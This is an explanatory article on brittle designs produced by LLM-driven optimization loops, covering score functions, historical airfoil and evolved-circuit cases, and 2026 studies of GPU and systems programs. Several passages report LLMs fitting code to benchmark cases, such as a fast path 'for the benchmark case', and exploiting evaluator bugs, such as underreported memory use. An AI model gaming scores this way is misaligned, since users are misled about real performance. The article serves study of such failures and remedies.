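# Brittle designs from AI optimizers scored on narrow conditions, and the remedies of robust design

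## The optimization loop and the conditions its score covers

A design is brittle if it performs well under the conditions its makers tested and much worse under other conditions it will plausibly meet. A cooling controller that saves energy in summer but wastes it in winter is brittle, and so is a program that runs fast on a thousand records but very slowly on a million. The problem is much older than AI, and most of the remedies come from robust design and robust optimization, branches of engineering and applied mathematics that study how to choose a design when the conditions it will face are uncertain.

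Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, now improve algorithms, chips and mechanical parts by proposing a design, reading its score and trying again, sometimes thousands of times. Such a loop is an AI optimizer. The design is whatever the loop changes, such as a shape, a program, a scheduling rule or a controller. A scenario is one set of test conditions, such as a load, a wind speed or an input size. The score function is the program that tests each design in chosen scenarios and returns the number that the optimizer tries to improve. Whoever writes that program decides which conditions count, and conditions left out of it don't affect the search.

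### How the loop runs

A person starts the loop by supplying a description of the task, a first design that works (however poorly) and the score function. From there it runs by itself:

1. The LLM reads the task, some earlier designs and usually their scores, and writes a new design, typically as code or as a file of settings.
2. A program builds the design and runs it in each scored scenario, on real hardware or in a simulator.
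3. The score function checks the hard requirements, such as a correct output or a temperature limit, and turns the results into a number.
4. The loop keeps the design if the number is good enough and discards it otherwise.
5. The LLM proposes again with the new result in view, until the budget is gone. The loop then returns the best-scoring design that met the requirements.

*Frontier-Eng* (2026), a benchmark of 47 engineering tasks for AI agents, defines the output as s* = max sₜ, the highest score among the attempts t within the budget that satisfied the hard requirements. Attempts that break a requirement still use up budget.

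Researchers had already coupled LLMs to automatic scoring when Google DeepMind built FunSearch. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) used FunSearch to evolve short Python functions and found new results in combinatorics. FunSearch's successor, AlphaEvolve, edits whole code files and can spend hours on a single evaluation (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). In each pass, AlphaEvolve samples a parent program and a few others as inspiration, builds a prompt from them, has the LLM write an edit, applies the edit, runs the evaluator, and stores the result.

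These loops now do ordinary engineering work. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that a scheduling rule the system found recovers on average 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources, and Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports further uses in chip circuits, cache policies and delivery routes. The loops have also been applied to mechanical parts. Starostina, Hermann and colleagues' *AI agents can redesign engineering parts* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra redesigned a magnesium stent within 15 simulations. In Mashak and Schrum's *Agentic Optimization* (2026), the LLM picks and configures a conventional optimizer instead of proposing designs itself. The score function has the same role there, so the same problem can arise.

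Frontier-Eng's data-centre task shows what a score function looks like in practice. The design is a control policy that decides each hour when to run deferrable computing jobs, how hard to cool and when to use a battery. The score function runs the policy through four fixed scenarios of 192 hours each, with different seasons and different carbon intensities of the electricity grid. In each scenario it computes

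100 · √(0.85 · carbon saved + 0.15 · water saved) − 5 per dropped job − 0.5 per overdue job,

with both savings as fractions of what a do-nothing policy uses. It replaces any negative result with zero and averages the four numbers.

Two details of the task matter for brittleness: the agent can read the four scenarios in the task description, and no scenario can score below zero. A policy that scores 40 in three scenarios but drops dozens of jobs in the fourth and scores zero there averages 30, which beats a policy that scores 28 in all four. *Frontier-Eng* warns that a policy tuned for summer cooling may fail under winter conditions. Including both seasons in the score helps, but the 768 simulated hours cover less than 9% of a year.

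Scores cover so few conditions because evaluation takes a lot of time and computing. In *Autonomous Discovery of Wireless Communications Algorithms*, Aït Aoudia, Hoydis and colleagues (2026) used a loop to design radio receivers and found that evaluation typically took the largest share of both. Wireless researchers test algorithms by simulating many random transmissions. More transmissions make the score more accurate but leave room for fewer rounds of search when computing time is fixed, so whoever writes the score function is under constant pressure to test less.

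### Measured score and true score

Write f(x, s) for the cost of design x in scenario s: energy, running time, peak stress, anything of which less is better. (AlphaEvolve only maximizes, so Google Cloud tells its users to put a minus sign in front of a quantity such as latency.) The measured score is the average over the N scored scenarios:

M(x) = (1/N) · Σ f(x, sᵢ), for i = 1, …, N.

The true score is the expectation over the scenarios the design will meet in use:

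T(x) = E[f(x, s)], with s drawn from P,

where P is the probability distribution of conditions in service. Brittleness is the gap between the two, T(x) − M(x). A large positive gap means that the design costs much more in use than it did during the search.

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, apply the same subtraction to agents that develop machine-learning models. Their measured score is the error on a validation set that the agent queries repeatedly, and their true score is the expected error on the whole population. They start from the puzzle that this reuse should in principle open a wide gap between the two scores, but in machine learning the gap has mostly stayed small. It helps that the validation examples are drawn at random from the same population on which the model will be judged.

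Engineers often lack that advantage. They pick scenarios by hand, from a standard, from last year's logs or from whatever the simulator handles easily, and M(x) averages only over those scenarios, however many there are. For example, simulating a thousand summer days does not test a design under January conditions. A gap can therefore arise in two ways. The search may favour designs that were lucky on the particular scenarios in the score, which can happen even when those scenarios are a fair sample. Or the scenarios may not represent P, in which case adding more of the same kind does not correct the mismatch.

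Randomness within a single scenario poses a similar problem. *Frontier-Eng* handles random simulations by averaging repeated runs with fixed seeds, the numbers that start a random-number generator. Fixed seeds make scores comparable, but a design can adapt to them as it can to any other fixed condition. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026), which covers an agent for aerospace control problems, notes that the agent searches on single noisy results, while any honest claim concerns their mean. Its remedy is to rerun the winning configuration with new seeds after the search ends.

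Engineers cannot compute T(x) exactly because nobody knows P exactly. Instead, they usually rely on a set of held-out scenarios, which they keep from the optimizer and use only to test its final design. Transfer is how much of a gain on the scored scenarios also appears on the held-out ones.

Scoring a design on narrow conditions can leave it brittle, but such a design can also perform very well outside those conditions. Romera-Paredes and colleagues evolved a rule for packing items into bins as they arrive, and scored it only on generated problems of one size. On standard test problems of the same size, the evolved rule used 5.30% more bins than a theoretical minimum, against 5.81% for best fit, a common rule that puts each item in the fullest bin with room for it. The evolved rule's advantage grew on the largest problems in that test collection, which the loop had never scored, where the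 figures were 2.47% and 4.94%.

### Three failures that look alike

When a design with a good score disappoints in service, the cause may be any of three, and each needs its own cure.

The design may have fitted the scored conditions, meaning that it scores well by relying on features that other conditions lack. In this case, the score function works as its author intended and the simulator is accurate. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) describes programs for graphics processors in which an LLM wrote a fast branch for the benchmark's input size and left a slow one for every other size.

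A design may also exploit a bug in the evaluator, so that its score is wrong even for the scenarios the score covers. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, describes programs that return an unexpected data type, which causes the evaluation function to wrongly give them a high score. *Vulcan* (2025) describes a less obvious case, in which an LLM wrote fifty rules for managing a cache, a small fast memory that has to keep evicting old items. Each rule had to report how much memory its own bookkeeping used, and all fifty reported too little. The search produced rules that beat first-in-first-out eviction by 3% to 5.1%, but part of that gain came from the unreported memory.

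A score function can also reward the wrong thing without containing a bug. Google Cloud gives the example of a program that plays matches. Wins alone are a coarse signal, so the author may add the share of possible points, multiplied by a weight. The weight has to stay below 1, because above that a program can raise its score by piling up points while losing matches.

The third cause is simulator error, where the scenario is realistic but the model computes the wrong physics for it. Aït Aoudia and colleagues note that algorithms that do well in simulation may behave unexpectedly inside a full system, where the reason is hard to find. Starostina and colleagues simulated only the stent's expansion in their loop, then ran one improved design through a fuller model that included crimping and damage.

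An engineer can tell the causes apart by changing one thing at a time. If the design scores much worse on new scenarios in the same simulator, it was overfitted to the old ones. If its score on the old scenarios collapses after someone fixes the score function, the high score depended on a bug in that function. To detect simulator error, the engineer has to compare the simulator's results with those of a better model or a physical test under the same conditions.

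Brittleness, as defined above, is a case of the first failure, overfitting to the scored conditions, while the usual defences target the second, tampering with the evaluator. *Frontier-Eng* makes its evaluators read-only, runs each candidate in an isolated directory and takes scores from the evaluator's own logs. A controller overfitted to four particular weeks of weather passes all of these checks because it has not tampered with anything. Where a task allows it, the benchmark also uses several seeds, random inputs or several scenarios, and this is the only one of its safeguards that addresses overfitting.

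The categories can overlap. *A Case Study of a Multi-Agent Kernel-Optimization Loop* (2026) describes agents that wrote programs for an unfamiliar AI chip and proposed shortcuts that worked because the test inputs never changed. Such a shortcut can both earn a false score and fit the program to the scored scenarios. The study recommends a grader that draws varied inputs, which helps prevent both problems.

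### What can vary

The list of things that a score function might hold fixed is long, but most of them fall under a few heads:

- Operating conditions, such as the outdoor temperature around a data centre or the wind on a drone's inspection route.
- Loads and workloads: the forces on a bracket, the sequence of requests to a memory allocator, the mix of jobs on a cluster.
- Manufacturing tolerances. A wall comes out of the factory slightly thinner than the drawing, and an optimizer that has shaved the part down to its stress limit has left no room for that.
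- Material data. *Frontier-Eng* has a battery task that asks for the fastest safe charging profile and scores it in a simulator with one fixed set of cell parameters. Real cells differ from one another, and they age.
- Scale: the number of items to pack, the size of a grid, the length of an input.

In the battery case, a profile that keeps the simulated cell just under its temperature limit can push a different cell over it. A design that met every hard requirement during the search may therefore violate one in use, rather than just score slightly worse.

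A mismatch between simulated and real material properties can come from variation between parts or from simulator error. If a property varies from part to part, a score function can sample its possible values as scenarios. But when the simulator has the same wrong value for every part, sampling around that value may never reach the right one.

*Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), a report on using AlphaEvolve in algebraic geometry, draws the general conclusion that the system optimizes whatever the test harness measures, so a result can't be interpreted apart from the test set, the penalty terms and the stopping rule. For an engineer, this means that a score is incomplete without the list of scenarios it covers.

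### Three designs and four scenarios

Suppose a cooling controller will meet four kinds of weather, from an ordinary day (scenario 1) to a rare heatwave (scenario 4), and an optimization loop has produced three candidates. The numbers are scores in arbitrary units, and lower is better.

| | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 | Scenario 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
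| Design A | 10 | 14 | 22 | 40 |
| Design B | 13 | 14 | 16 | 24 |
| Design C | 18 | 18 | 18 | 19 |

A loop that scores only the first scenario picks A, which scores 10, compared with 13 for B and 18 for C. It would pick A even if it found B first, because A would improve on B's score. In use, A's expected cost is 0.4 × 10 + 0.3 × 14 + 0.2 × 22 + 0.1 × 40 = 16.6, so its brittleness is 16.6 − 10 = 6.6. B has an expected cost of 15.0 and a brittleness of 2.0, while C has an expected cost of 18.1 and a brittleness of 0.1.

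Half of A's gap of 6.6 comes from its own weakness in the harder scenarios. The other half comes from the scenarios themselves, because heatwaves raise costs for every design. Even an operator who could switch to the cheapest of the three designs for each kind of weather would pay 13.3 on average. A design with a small gap can still be a poor choice. C has almost no gap, but its expected cost is the highest of the three.

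Whether C is worth having anyway depends on what a cost of 40 represents. A's low costs on ordinary days can make up for a large electricity bill, but perhaps nothing can make up for a data centre shutting down in the heat. The following sections apply several methods to these same three designs, and the methods give that one bad day very different weights.

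## Designs tuned to one operating condition: airfoils and evolved circuits

Optimizers produced brittle designs for engineers long before language models proposed any. In 1977 Hicks and Vanderplaats had a computer reshape an airfoil, the cross-section of a wing, to cut its drag at 0.75 times the speed of sound. Padula and Li write in *Options for Robust Airfoil Optimization Under Uncertainty* that drag fell at that speed but rose at nearby speeds, such as 0.70 times the speed of sound.

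Two later cases, an airfoil and an electronic circuit, are more instructive because the engineers then looked for the physical features that produced the gain. The optimizers followed fixed mathematical rules instead of an LLM's suggestions, but the optimization loop was much the same.

### A bump for every scored condition

*Pros and Cons of Airfoil Optimization* (Drela, 1998) starts from the DAE-11, an airfoil that Drela had designed by traditional methods in 1987 for the human-powered aircraft Daedalus. The goal was to minimize the drag coefficient. Each scenario was one value of the lift coefficient, which measures how much lift the wing must produce for its size and speed, so it rises when the aircraft slows down. The aircraft would fly at lift coefficients between about 1.0 and 1.5.

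The optimizer changed the shape by adding waves to the surface:

Δn(s) = Σ Gₖ · (1/k) · sin(kπs), for k = 1, …, K.

Here s runs from 0 to 1 along one side of the airfoil, Δn is the distance the surface moves in or out, and the amplitudes Gₖ are the design variables. Waves with a higher k are shorter, so a larger K allows finer detail.

With no limits on the shape, 40 waves soon produced a very thin airfoil that nobody could build. After several attempts Drela settled on five constraints, which fixed the thickness at two places, the angles of the front and rear edges, and the wing's tendency to pitch nose-down. Each constraint uses up one variable. With 40 variables left over, the optimizer cut the drag coefficient at a lift coefficient of 1.25 from about 0.0099 to 0.0084, or 16%. (Drela's text gives the saving as 13% and misplaces the decimal point in both drag values, but their ratio works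 out at 16%.)

The drag reduction came from a very small bump that the optimizer added to the wing's surface. On a slow wing like this one, the thin layer of air next to the surface starts out smooth, separates partway back, turns turbulent and reattaches. The pocket of stagnant air underneath is called a separation bubble, and the mixing where it closes adds drag. The bump filled the bubble, so the air reattached with less mixing.

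But the bubble moves when the lift coefficient changes. At lower lift, the air separates from the bump itself and forms a bigger bubble than it would without the bump. At higher lift, the point where the air turns turbulent moves forward much faster than usual, so friction rises and the wing soon stalls. As Drela allowed more variables, the airfoil's score improved but it got worse in practice, because the range of lift over which it beat the old one shrank almost to nothing.

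The obvious remedy is to score more conditions, and Drela tried two and then six:

| Scored lift coefficients | Shape variables | Bumps | Drag compared with the DAE-11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 40 | 1 | 16% lower at 1.25, with almost no benefit on either side |
| 1.0 and 1.5 | 60 | 2 | Low at the two scored values, with a significant penalty away from them |
| 0.8, 1.0, 1.2, 1.4, 1.5 and 1.6 | 90 | 6 | Slightly lower over the lower part of the range, with small rises between scored values |

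Each added condition produced another bump where the bubble sits in that condition. Halfway between two scored values, the bubble lies in the valley between two bumps, where nothing helps the air reattach, so drag rises. Drela judged the two-condition airfoil still worse in practice than the original. The six-condition airfoil was much better behaved, though Drela called it "rather silly" and doubted that even the most experienced aerodynamicist could have foreseen it.

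In each of these runs, the optimizer correctly solved the problem Drela had posed. The list of conditions was wrong, and Drela stresses that this was not at all obvious beforehand, even after a good deal of work on the constraints.

### Why shock waves make the effect severe

Airliners cruise just below the speed of sound, where the air accelerates over the top of the wing, becomes supersonic and then usually slows down abruptly in a shock wave. The shock causes wave drag, which rises very steeply with speed. Poole, Allen and Rendall (2017), in *Objective Function and Constraints for Robust Transonic Aerofoil Optimization*, use an approximate formula known as Lock's fourth-power rule:

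wave drag coefficient = k · (M − M_c)⁴,

where M is the flight speed as a fraction of the speed of sound (the Mach number), M_c is the critical value above which wave drag begins, and k is a constant for the airfoil. If M_c is 0.70, going from 0.72 to 0.74 multiplies wave drag by sixteen.

An optimizer scored at a single speed can therefore gain a lot by eliminating the shock, and it can often do so if it has enough freedom over the shape. But the mathematician Cathleen Morawetz proved that if an airfoil has no shock at one transonic speed, a shock appears when the speed changes slightly. According to Poole and colleagues, it tends to be a single shock at higher speeds and a double one at lower speeds. So the design with the best score at one speed performs worse at speeds on either side, and the loss grows quickly because of the fourth power.

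Drela ran this case too, starting from the RAE 2822, a well-known airfoil. With designs scored only at Mach 0.74, the optimizer removed the shock and cut the drag coefficient by 37%, from 0.0178 to 0.0112. It added a slight bump about halfway back, which slowed the supersonic air gradually, and flattened the surface in front of the bump. At lower speeds, the flattened part caused a strong shock, and drag was considerably higher than on the original airfoil. Above Mach 0.74, the air sped up as it passed the bump, and a strong shock formed there.

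An airfoil scored at two speeds, Mach 0.68 and 0.74, had two bumps and showed no improvement above Mach 0.74. Drela then used four speeds between Mach 0.68 and 0.76, with more weight on the higher ones. He considered the result an attractive improvement on the original, apart from a thin rear edge, a hollow underneath and a stronger nose-down tendency. It still had four bumps, which were too slight to notice on a drawing but visible in a plot of the pressure waves. These bumps were much milder than those on the low-speed airfoil, so a few well-chosen conditions can make a transonic design usable even if some slight bumps remain.

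### A circuit that depended on its own patch of silicon

An airfoil optimizer can exploit only the physics in its flow simulator. Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, removed that limit for evolved circuits by testing every candidate on real hardware. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes a resulting circuit that distinguishes a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. The hardware was a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose cells and connections can be rearranged by software. Thompson used a corner of 10 × 10 cells, fully configured by 1,800 bits.

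The search used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly breeds a new generation of designs from the better ones in the last, with random changes. Each generation had 50 designs. The algorithm configured the chip with each design, applied five bursts of each tone and measured the difference between the average output voltages for the two tones. Each test took five seconds, and the full run of 5,000 generations took two to three weeks. The circuit had no clock or external parts for timing the input, and its cells respond within a few nanoseconds, far less than the tones' periods of 0.1 and 1 millisecond. Many people had thought the task impossible under these conditions.

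The final circuit performed the task almost perfectly with 32 cells. Thompson identified them by forcing cells to a constant output, one after another, and keeping each change that did not hurt performance. Some of the 32 had no connected path to the output. They must have affected their neighbours in some other way, and Thompson suggests the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling. A digital designer would not use such effects. The search used them because they helped on that particular piece of silicon and the score measured only the output voltage.

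The temperature of the chip had varied by about 10 °C during the run, and the circuit worked perfectly across that range but made errors outside it. When Thompson heated the chip to 43.0 °C with a light bulb, the output for the 10 kHz tone, which should have stayed high, went low for a small fraction of the time. At 23.5 °C, with the laboratory windows open on a cool evening, the output for the 1 kHz tone, which should have stayed low, sometimes went high. The circuit's timing depended entirely on the electrical properties of its components, which change with temperature.

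The circuit's performance also depended on its position on the chip. When Thompson loaded the final population into a different region of the same chip, the score of the previously best circuit fell by about 7%. Another member of the population came within 0.1% of perfect there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. Gordon and Bentley's review, *On Evolvable Hardware*, adds that the design also did not transfer to a different chip of the same type.

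### Scoring on several chips at once

Thompson concluded that the test should include the conditions the circuit had to tolerate. He planned to score every candidate on about ten chips from separate batches, held at different temperatures and supply voltages. Gordon and Bentley report that he then evolved the final population of the first experiment further on five chips, held at the limits of a stated range of conditions that included temperature, power supply, differences in manufacture and position on the chip. A degree of robustness evolved in four cases out of five.

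Thompson and Layzell (2000), in *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design*, went on to evolve a tone discriminator with robustness as an explicit aim. Silva and Floriano (2009), in *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronic Design*, summarize the method. The search held one design at a time, made three random changes to it, tested the result on four chips simultaneously and undid the changes if the score fell. The score was

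F = min(E₁, E₂, E₃, E₄),

where E is how well the circuit separated the two tones on one chip, minus a penalty for an unsteady output. Because only the worst chip counted, a trick that worked on three chips and failed on the fourth earned nothing. The resulting circuit worked almost perfectly and withstood changes of temperature, though nobody could explain exactly how.

Each candidate needed four tests instead of one. At five seconds a test, as in the first experiment, testing four chips in turn would take 20 seconds per candidate and stretch a run of two to three weeks to two or three months. Testing them in parallel avoids the delay, so the added cost is mostly hardware. An airfoil designer with a fixed amount of computing cannot avoid the delay this way, because every added condition needs another flow calculation.

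The use of several chips may not fully explain the later circuit's robustness. Thompson and Layzell also gave the search the option of synchronizing each cell to a clock, which is a much steadier time reference than the temperature-dependent delays the first circuit relied on.

### Design freedom against the number of conditions

When a design has more freedom than the scored conditions pin down, the search spends the surplus on details that help only there. A little linear algebra explains why. Suppose a design has m variables and the score covers n scenarios. A small change δ in the variables changes the cost in scenario s by about

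g(s) · δ,

where g(s) is a vector of m numbers, the sensitivity of that cost to each variable. If the vectors for the n scored scenarios are independent, which is possible only when n is no larger than m, then some δ lowers all n scored costs at once. Nothing follows for a scenario in between, unless its g resembles a blend of those of its scored neighbours. For the bumps it does not, because a bump at one spot matters only while the bubble sits there.

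Performance at the unscored conditions rarely improves by luck when the starting design is already good, because most changes to a good design make it worse. As Drela puts it, "the number of poor airfoils vastly exceeds the number of good airfoils".

Drela concluded that the number of scored conditions should grow in proportion to the number of design variables. More variables allow finer features, which can fit into narrower gaps between conditions, so the conditions must be closer together. With enough conditions, the bumps would merge into a smooth surface. None of the runs tested this directly, since even the best-covered low-speed airfoil had six conditions for 90 variables. Drela extrapolated the proportion from the trend, although Poole and colleagues note that a later mathematical argument supported it.

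Following this rule takes a lot of computation. Drela's optimizer typically needed several times as many steps as there were variables, and each step requires a flow calculation for every condition. If the number of conditions grows in proportion to the number of variables, the total grows with the square of the number of variables, from several hundred calculations for 10 variables to several tens of thousands for 100.

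Programs have this kind of freedom too. Gallego describes a fast branch for a single input size, which is the software equivalent of an airfoil bump at one lift coefficient. An LLM that edits whole files can always add another branch, so a program has no fixed number of variables to match with conditions.

### When a single-condition optimum stays usable

Comparing the number of design variables with the number of test conditions can warn that a design may be brittle, but it can also overstate the risk. Thompson and Layzell used only four chips to evolve a circuit with about a thousand adjustable switches, yet the result was robust. This is probably because any two chips differ slightly in all their delays, so a circuit that depends on one chip's exact delays will probably fail on the others.

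A smooth response also helps, because much the same changes then improve the design in neighbouring scenarios. Thompson scored the first circuit at only two frequencies, but at its usual temperature it gave the correct steady output at every tested frequency above 4.5 kHz or below 1.6 kHz. The circuit was therefore brittle to changes in temperature and position but not in frequency, so it makes little sense to call a design robust without naming the conditions that can vary.

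Using few shape variables reduces the problem, because a shape built only from long waves cannot form a narrow bump. Drela recommends using as few as possible, but acknowledges that nobody knows the right number in advance and that too few may exclude a much better design. A low number also does not guarantee a robust design. Poole and colleagues describe shape variables extracted from a library of existing airfoils, and as few as six of these are enough to reach the optimum in transonic drag problems. If that optimum is shock-free, it is as isolated as one found with a hundred variables.

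Constraints can replace extra operating conditions, often with less computation, because checking the curvature of a surface takes no flow calculation. Designers can also constrain the search procedure. Padula and Li optimized an airfoil with 20 variables at only four speeds between Mach 0.70 and 0.80. At each step, they sought a modest reduction in drag and used the smallest change of shape that would achieve it. The airfoils stayed smooth, and a check at 24 speeds showed lower drag across the whole range. However, their flow model left out viscosity, so the optimizer had no separation bubbles to exploit.

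Digital electronics relies on constraints of this sort. Designers treat every gate as a perfect logic element and wait for its voltage to settle before using it. In return, Gordon and Bentley explain, the manufacturer guarantees that the design will work on any chip of that type within stated conditions. These constraints leave much of what the silicon could do unused, including everything that let Thompson's circuit work with only 32 cells.

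A better objective is sometimes enough to make a design less brittle. Poole and colleagues maximized an aircraft's range instead of minimizing its drag, and let the optimizer choose the flight speed while holding total lift fixed. Flying faster extends the range until wave drag outweighs the gain, so the best design has a weak shock when the problem includes a realistic lift requirement and the drag caused by producing lift. This design gives up some performance at its best speed but loses less at other speeds, and finding it takes no more computation than optimizing for a single condition.

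## How AI-optimized designs perform outside the scored conditions

Drela and Thompson explained how an optimizer fits a design to its scored conditions, but they studied too few cases to establish how often this happens. Several studies from 2026 tested the output of LLM-driven loops under conditions the loops had not scored. Two cover dozens of programs each, and another tests a single mechanical part in a more realistic simulation.

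### GPU programs in one held-out scenario

Gallego had LLMs speed up programs for the graphics processor (GPU) in Apple's M1 Pro chip. Ten of the 22 tasks come from scientific computing and the other twelve from cryptography. Gallego's *Metal-Sci* (2026) describes the scientific computing tasks in more detail. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 each attempted every task. Each run kept only the best program so far, and most runs lasted 10 to 15 rounds.

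Each task had three scored scenarios, which usually differed only in the size of the input. The score was a geometric mean,

score = (f₁ · f₂ · f₃)^(1/3),

where fᵢ is the program's speed in scenario i as a fraction of the highest speed the hardware can sustain. A wrong output in any of the three made the score zero. After the search, Gallego ran the final program in one held-out scenario, such as a new input size, different mathematical parameters or unevenly distributed data. The test was fair, since the instructions told the models to write programs that read these parameters at run time and work for any values.

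Gallego counted a run as a win if its final program scored at least 5% higher than the starting program. A win transferred if the program was also correct and at least 5% faster in the held-out scenario. Of the 65 runs that finished, 53 were wins. Of these, 37 transferred and 16 (30%) did not. The wins that did not transfer were 6 of 19 for Opus, 4 of 17 for Gemini and 6 of 17 for GPT-5.5.

| Cause of failure | Wins | Held-out speed (starting program = 1) |
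|---|---|---|
| Code tuned for the scored scenarios, with slower code for others | 9 | 0.23 to 1.01 |
| An error in code that never ran during the search | 2 | Wrong output |
| A strategy fitted to the scored data or sizes | 3 | 0.94 to 1.02 |
| No room for improvement in the held-out scenario | 2 | 1.00 to 1.01 |

GPT-5.5's program for three-dimensional Fourier transforms had the worst slowdown. It ran 2.95 times as fast as the starting program on cubes of data with sides of 32, 64 and 128, but only 0.23 times as fast on cubes with a side of 256. The program selected its method by side length, N, and used a fallback for any size it had no specific method for. The fallback's work grows as N², while a fast Fourier transform needs about N · log₂ N steps, so at N = 256 the fallback does roughly 32 times as much work.

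The models described such choices openly. On another task, Opus wrote that it would "Specialize the d=2 fast path (the benchmark case)". The resulting program ran 8.14 times as fast as the starting program in the scored scenarios, where d was always 2, but 10% slower where d was 3.

A program can also be tuned to its scored scenarios without containing a special-case branch that a reviewer could spot. In a task that multiplies numbers in a binary field, Opus rewrote a shared subroutine to use a small lookup table. The scored version of the task uses three copies of the subroutine in each thread, and the program ran 2.1 times as fast as the original. The held-out version needs fifteen copies, which overflow the processor's fastest memory, and the program ran at 0.34 times the original speed. Over ten rounds, Opus never mentioned the held-out version in its reasoning, although the program had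 to support it.

Errors in untested code are more dangerous, because the program stays fast but returns wrong results. In a task that draws random samples from a d-dimensional distribution, Opus wrote separate versions for the scored values of d, which were 8, 16 and 32, and used the version for 32 for all other values. The samples were wrong at d = 24. The correctness check ran in every round, but only at the three scored values. Gemini and GPT-5.5 solved the same task correctly, and at d = 24 their programs were 17.6 and 18.6 times as fast as the starting program. The other error, in a program by Gemini, came from a constant that was off by 5 in about nine billion.

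The value 24 lies between two scored values. The held-out grid sizes in three other tasks also lie between scored values, and the gains did not carry over to them, although in one of the three the hardware left no room for improvement. Drela similarly found that airfoil drag rose between the scored lift coefficients. Testing a range at three points therefore gives no assurance about the points in between when the design can treat each scored point separately.

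Fitting a design to the scored data is an even subtler problem. One cryptography task sorts points into buckets, and the points spread evenly in the scored scenarios. Gemini's program gave each bucket to a single worker. In the held-out data, one bucket received about 38% of the points, so one worker did much of the job while others waited, and a 6.87-fold gain shrank to 2%. Opus used a different data structure that also assumed an even spread, and its gain fell from 8.36-fold to 18%.

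Opus's program counts as one of the 37 transfers because 18% exceeds the 5% threshold. In another task, Opus's gain fell from 44-fold to 4.8-fold and also counted as a transfer. The 30% figure therefore leaves out a lot of partial loss. But some gains grew. In the sampling task, GPT-5.5's program was 7.19 times as fast in the scored scenarios and 18.6 times as fast in the held-out one.

Most of the failures were mild. Ten of the 16 programs ran slower than the starting program, but eight of those ten lost no more than 12%. Of the other six, four ran at about the original speed and two gave wrong results. A user who adopted one of these programs for the held-out scenario would usually have lost little beyond the promised gain, but would have had a small chance of a much worse result.

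The failure rate also depends on what counts as a failure. Not counting the two harmless cases as failures, because the hardware was already near its limit, gives 14 of 53, or 26%. Four of the 37 transfers came from programs with a special branch for the held-out scenario, which the task descriptions had disclosed by mistake. Counting those four as failures gives 38%, which is probably too high, because some would have transferred without the branch.

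Several other limits apply:

- Gallego used one chip and ran each combination of task and model once. A standard 95% interval for 16 out of 53 stretches from about 20% to 44%, and even that treats the runs as independent, although the three models worked on the same tasks.
- When Gallego repeated three of the runs, one failure came back at nearly the same size through a different shortcut. Another run no longer produced a win at all, so it had no gain to lose. The third, a successful transfer, succeeded again.
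- Small slowdowns may be noise. Gallego reports that held-out speeds can shift by tens of percentage points between sessions as the chip heats up and its caches fill, and therefore compares only speeds from the same session. LLMs assigned the causes, and a second one, working without the first one's grades, put two of the small losses down to noise.
- Gallego chose many of the held-out scenarios because they would expose particular shortcuts. Users whose conditions resemble the scored ones will see fewer failures than 30%.

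### System programs against their human originals

Gallego fixed one held-out scenario per task before the search began. In *AICHILLES*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) instead looked for scenarios in which each program does badly. They ran three LLM-driven optimizers (OpenEvolve, AdaEvolve and Engram) with two models (GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6) on five applications that manage computing systems, and kept the highest-scoring program from each of the 30 combinations. The gains were large on some tasks. With Opus, AdaEvolve raised the score by about 20% in placing models on GPUs and about 50% in scheduling database transactions.

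Their tool, AIChilles, generates valid workloads and runs both the evolved program and the human-written original on each. If the original returns a solution of quality q in time t with peak memory m, and the evolved program returns q′ in t′ with m′, the evolved program has a weakness if any valid workload makes one of these true:

- it crashes or returns an invalid result, and the original does not;
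- t′ > Fₜ · t, where Fₜ is a factor the user chooses;
- m′ > Fₘ · m, with a similar factor for memory;
- q′ < q.

The tool found 49 weaknesses: 25 in run time, 11 in memory, 7 crashes or invalid results, and 6 in solution quality. Zhou and colleagues grouped workloads that led to the same function in the code to avoid counting one flaw many times. The weaknesses clustered heavily in some programs. AdaEvolve with GPT-5 produced a transaction scheduler with nine weaknesses and a program for another application with none. Engram's programs, which stayed closer to the originals, had no memory or solution-quality weaknesses.

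### Placing models on GPUs

Zhou and colleagues began with a case they inspected by hand. A company that serves many LLMs from a shared cluster must decide which GPU each one runs on. Every LLM needs spare memory to cache the text it is processing, so a GPU comes under pressure when its models receive many requests and little memory is left. The score function, from a system called Prism, computes

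pressure = request load of the GPU's models / memory left for the cache.

It then finds the GPU under the most pressure in each test case, averages these worst values and rewards a low average.

The human-written program has 45 lines. It sorts the models by demand and puts each one on the GPU that currently has the lowest pressure. For M models and G GPUs, this takes about M · G steps.

OpenEvolve's version, written with Claude Opus 4.6, has 66 lines and still places one model at a time. But for each candidate GPU, it calculates the pressure after the placement and compares it with every other GPU, which takes about M · G² steps. On a cluster with ten times as many GPUs, the evolved program does a hundred times the work, while the original does only ten times as much. Engram's version has 456 lines. It tries several orderings and placement rules, and after each attempt it makes up to 25 passes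 over all pairs of GPUs, looking for useful swaps.

Both programs beat the original on the benchmark. But operators recompute the placement whenever demand shifts, and until a slow program finishes, the cluster runs on a placement that no longer suits the demand.

OpenEvolve's program can also produce worse placements. It ranks models by demand multiplied by size. This worked well on the benchmark, but a small model with very heavy demand may have to wait until the best GPUs are full. If a workload has many such models, the highest pressure on any GPU can be greater than with the simple rule. Zhou and colleagues argue from the code that Engram's program can also get stuck on poor placements, because it accepts a swap only if it helps immediately, but their automated search found no quality weakness in any Engram program.

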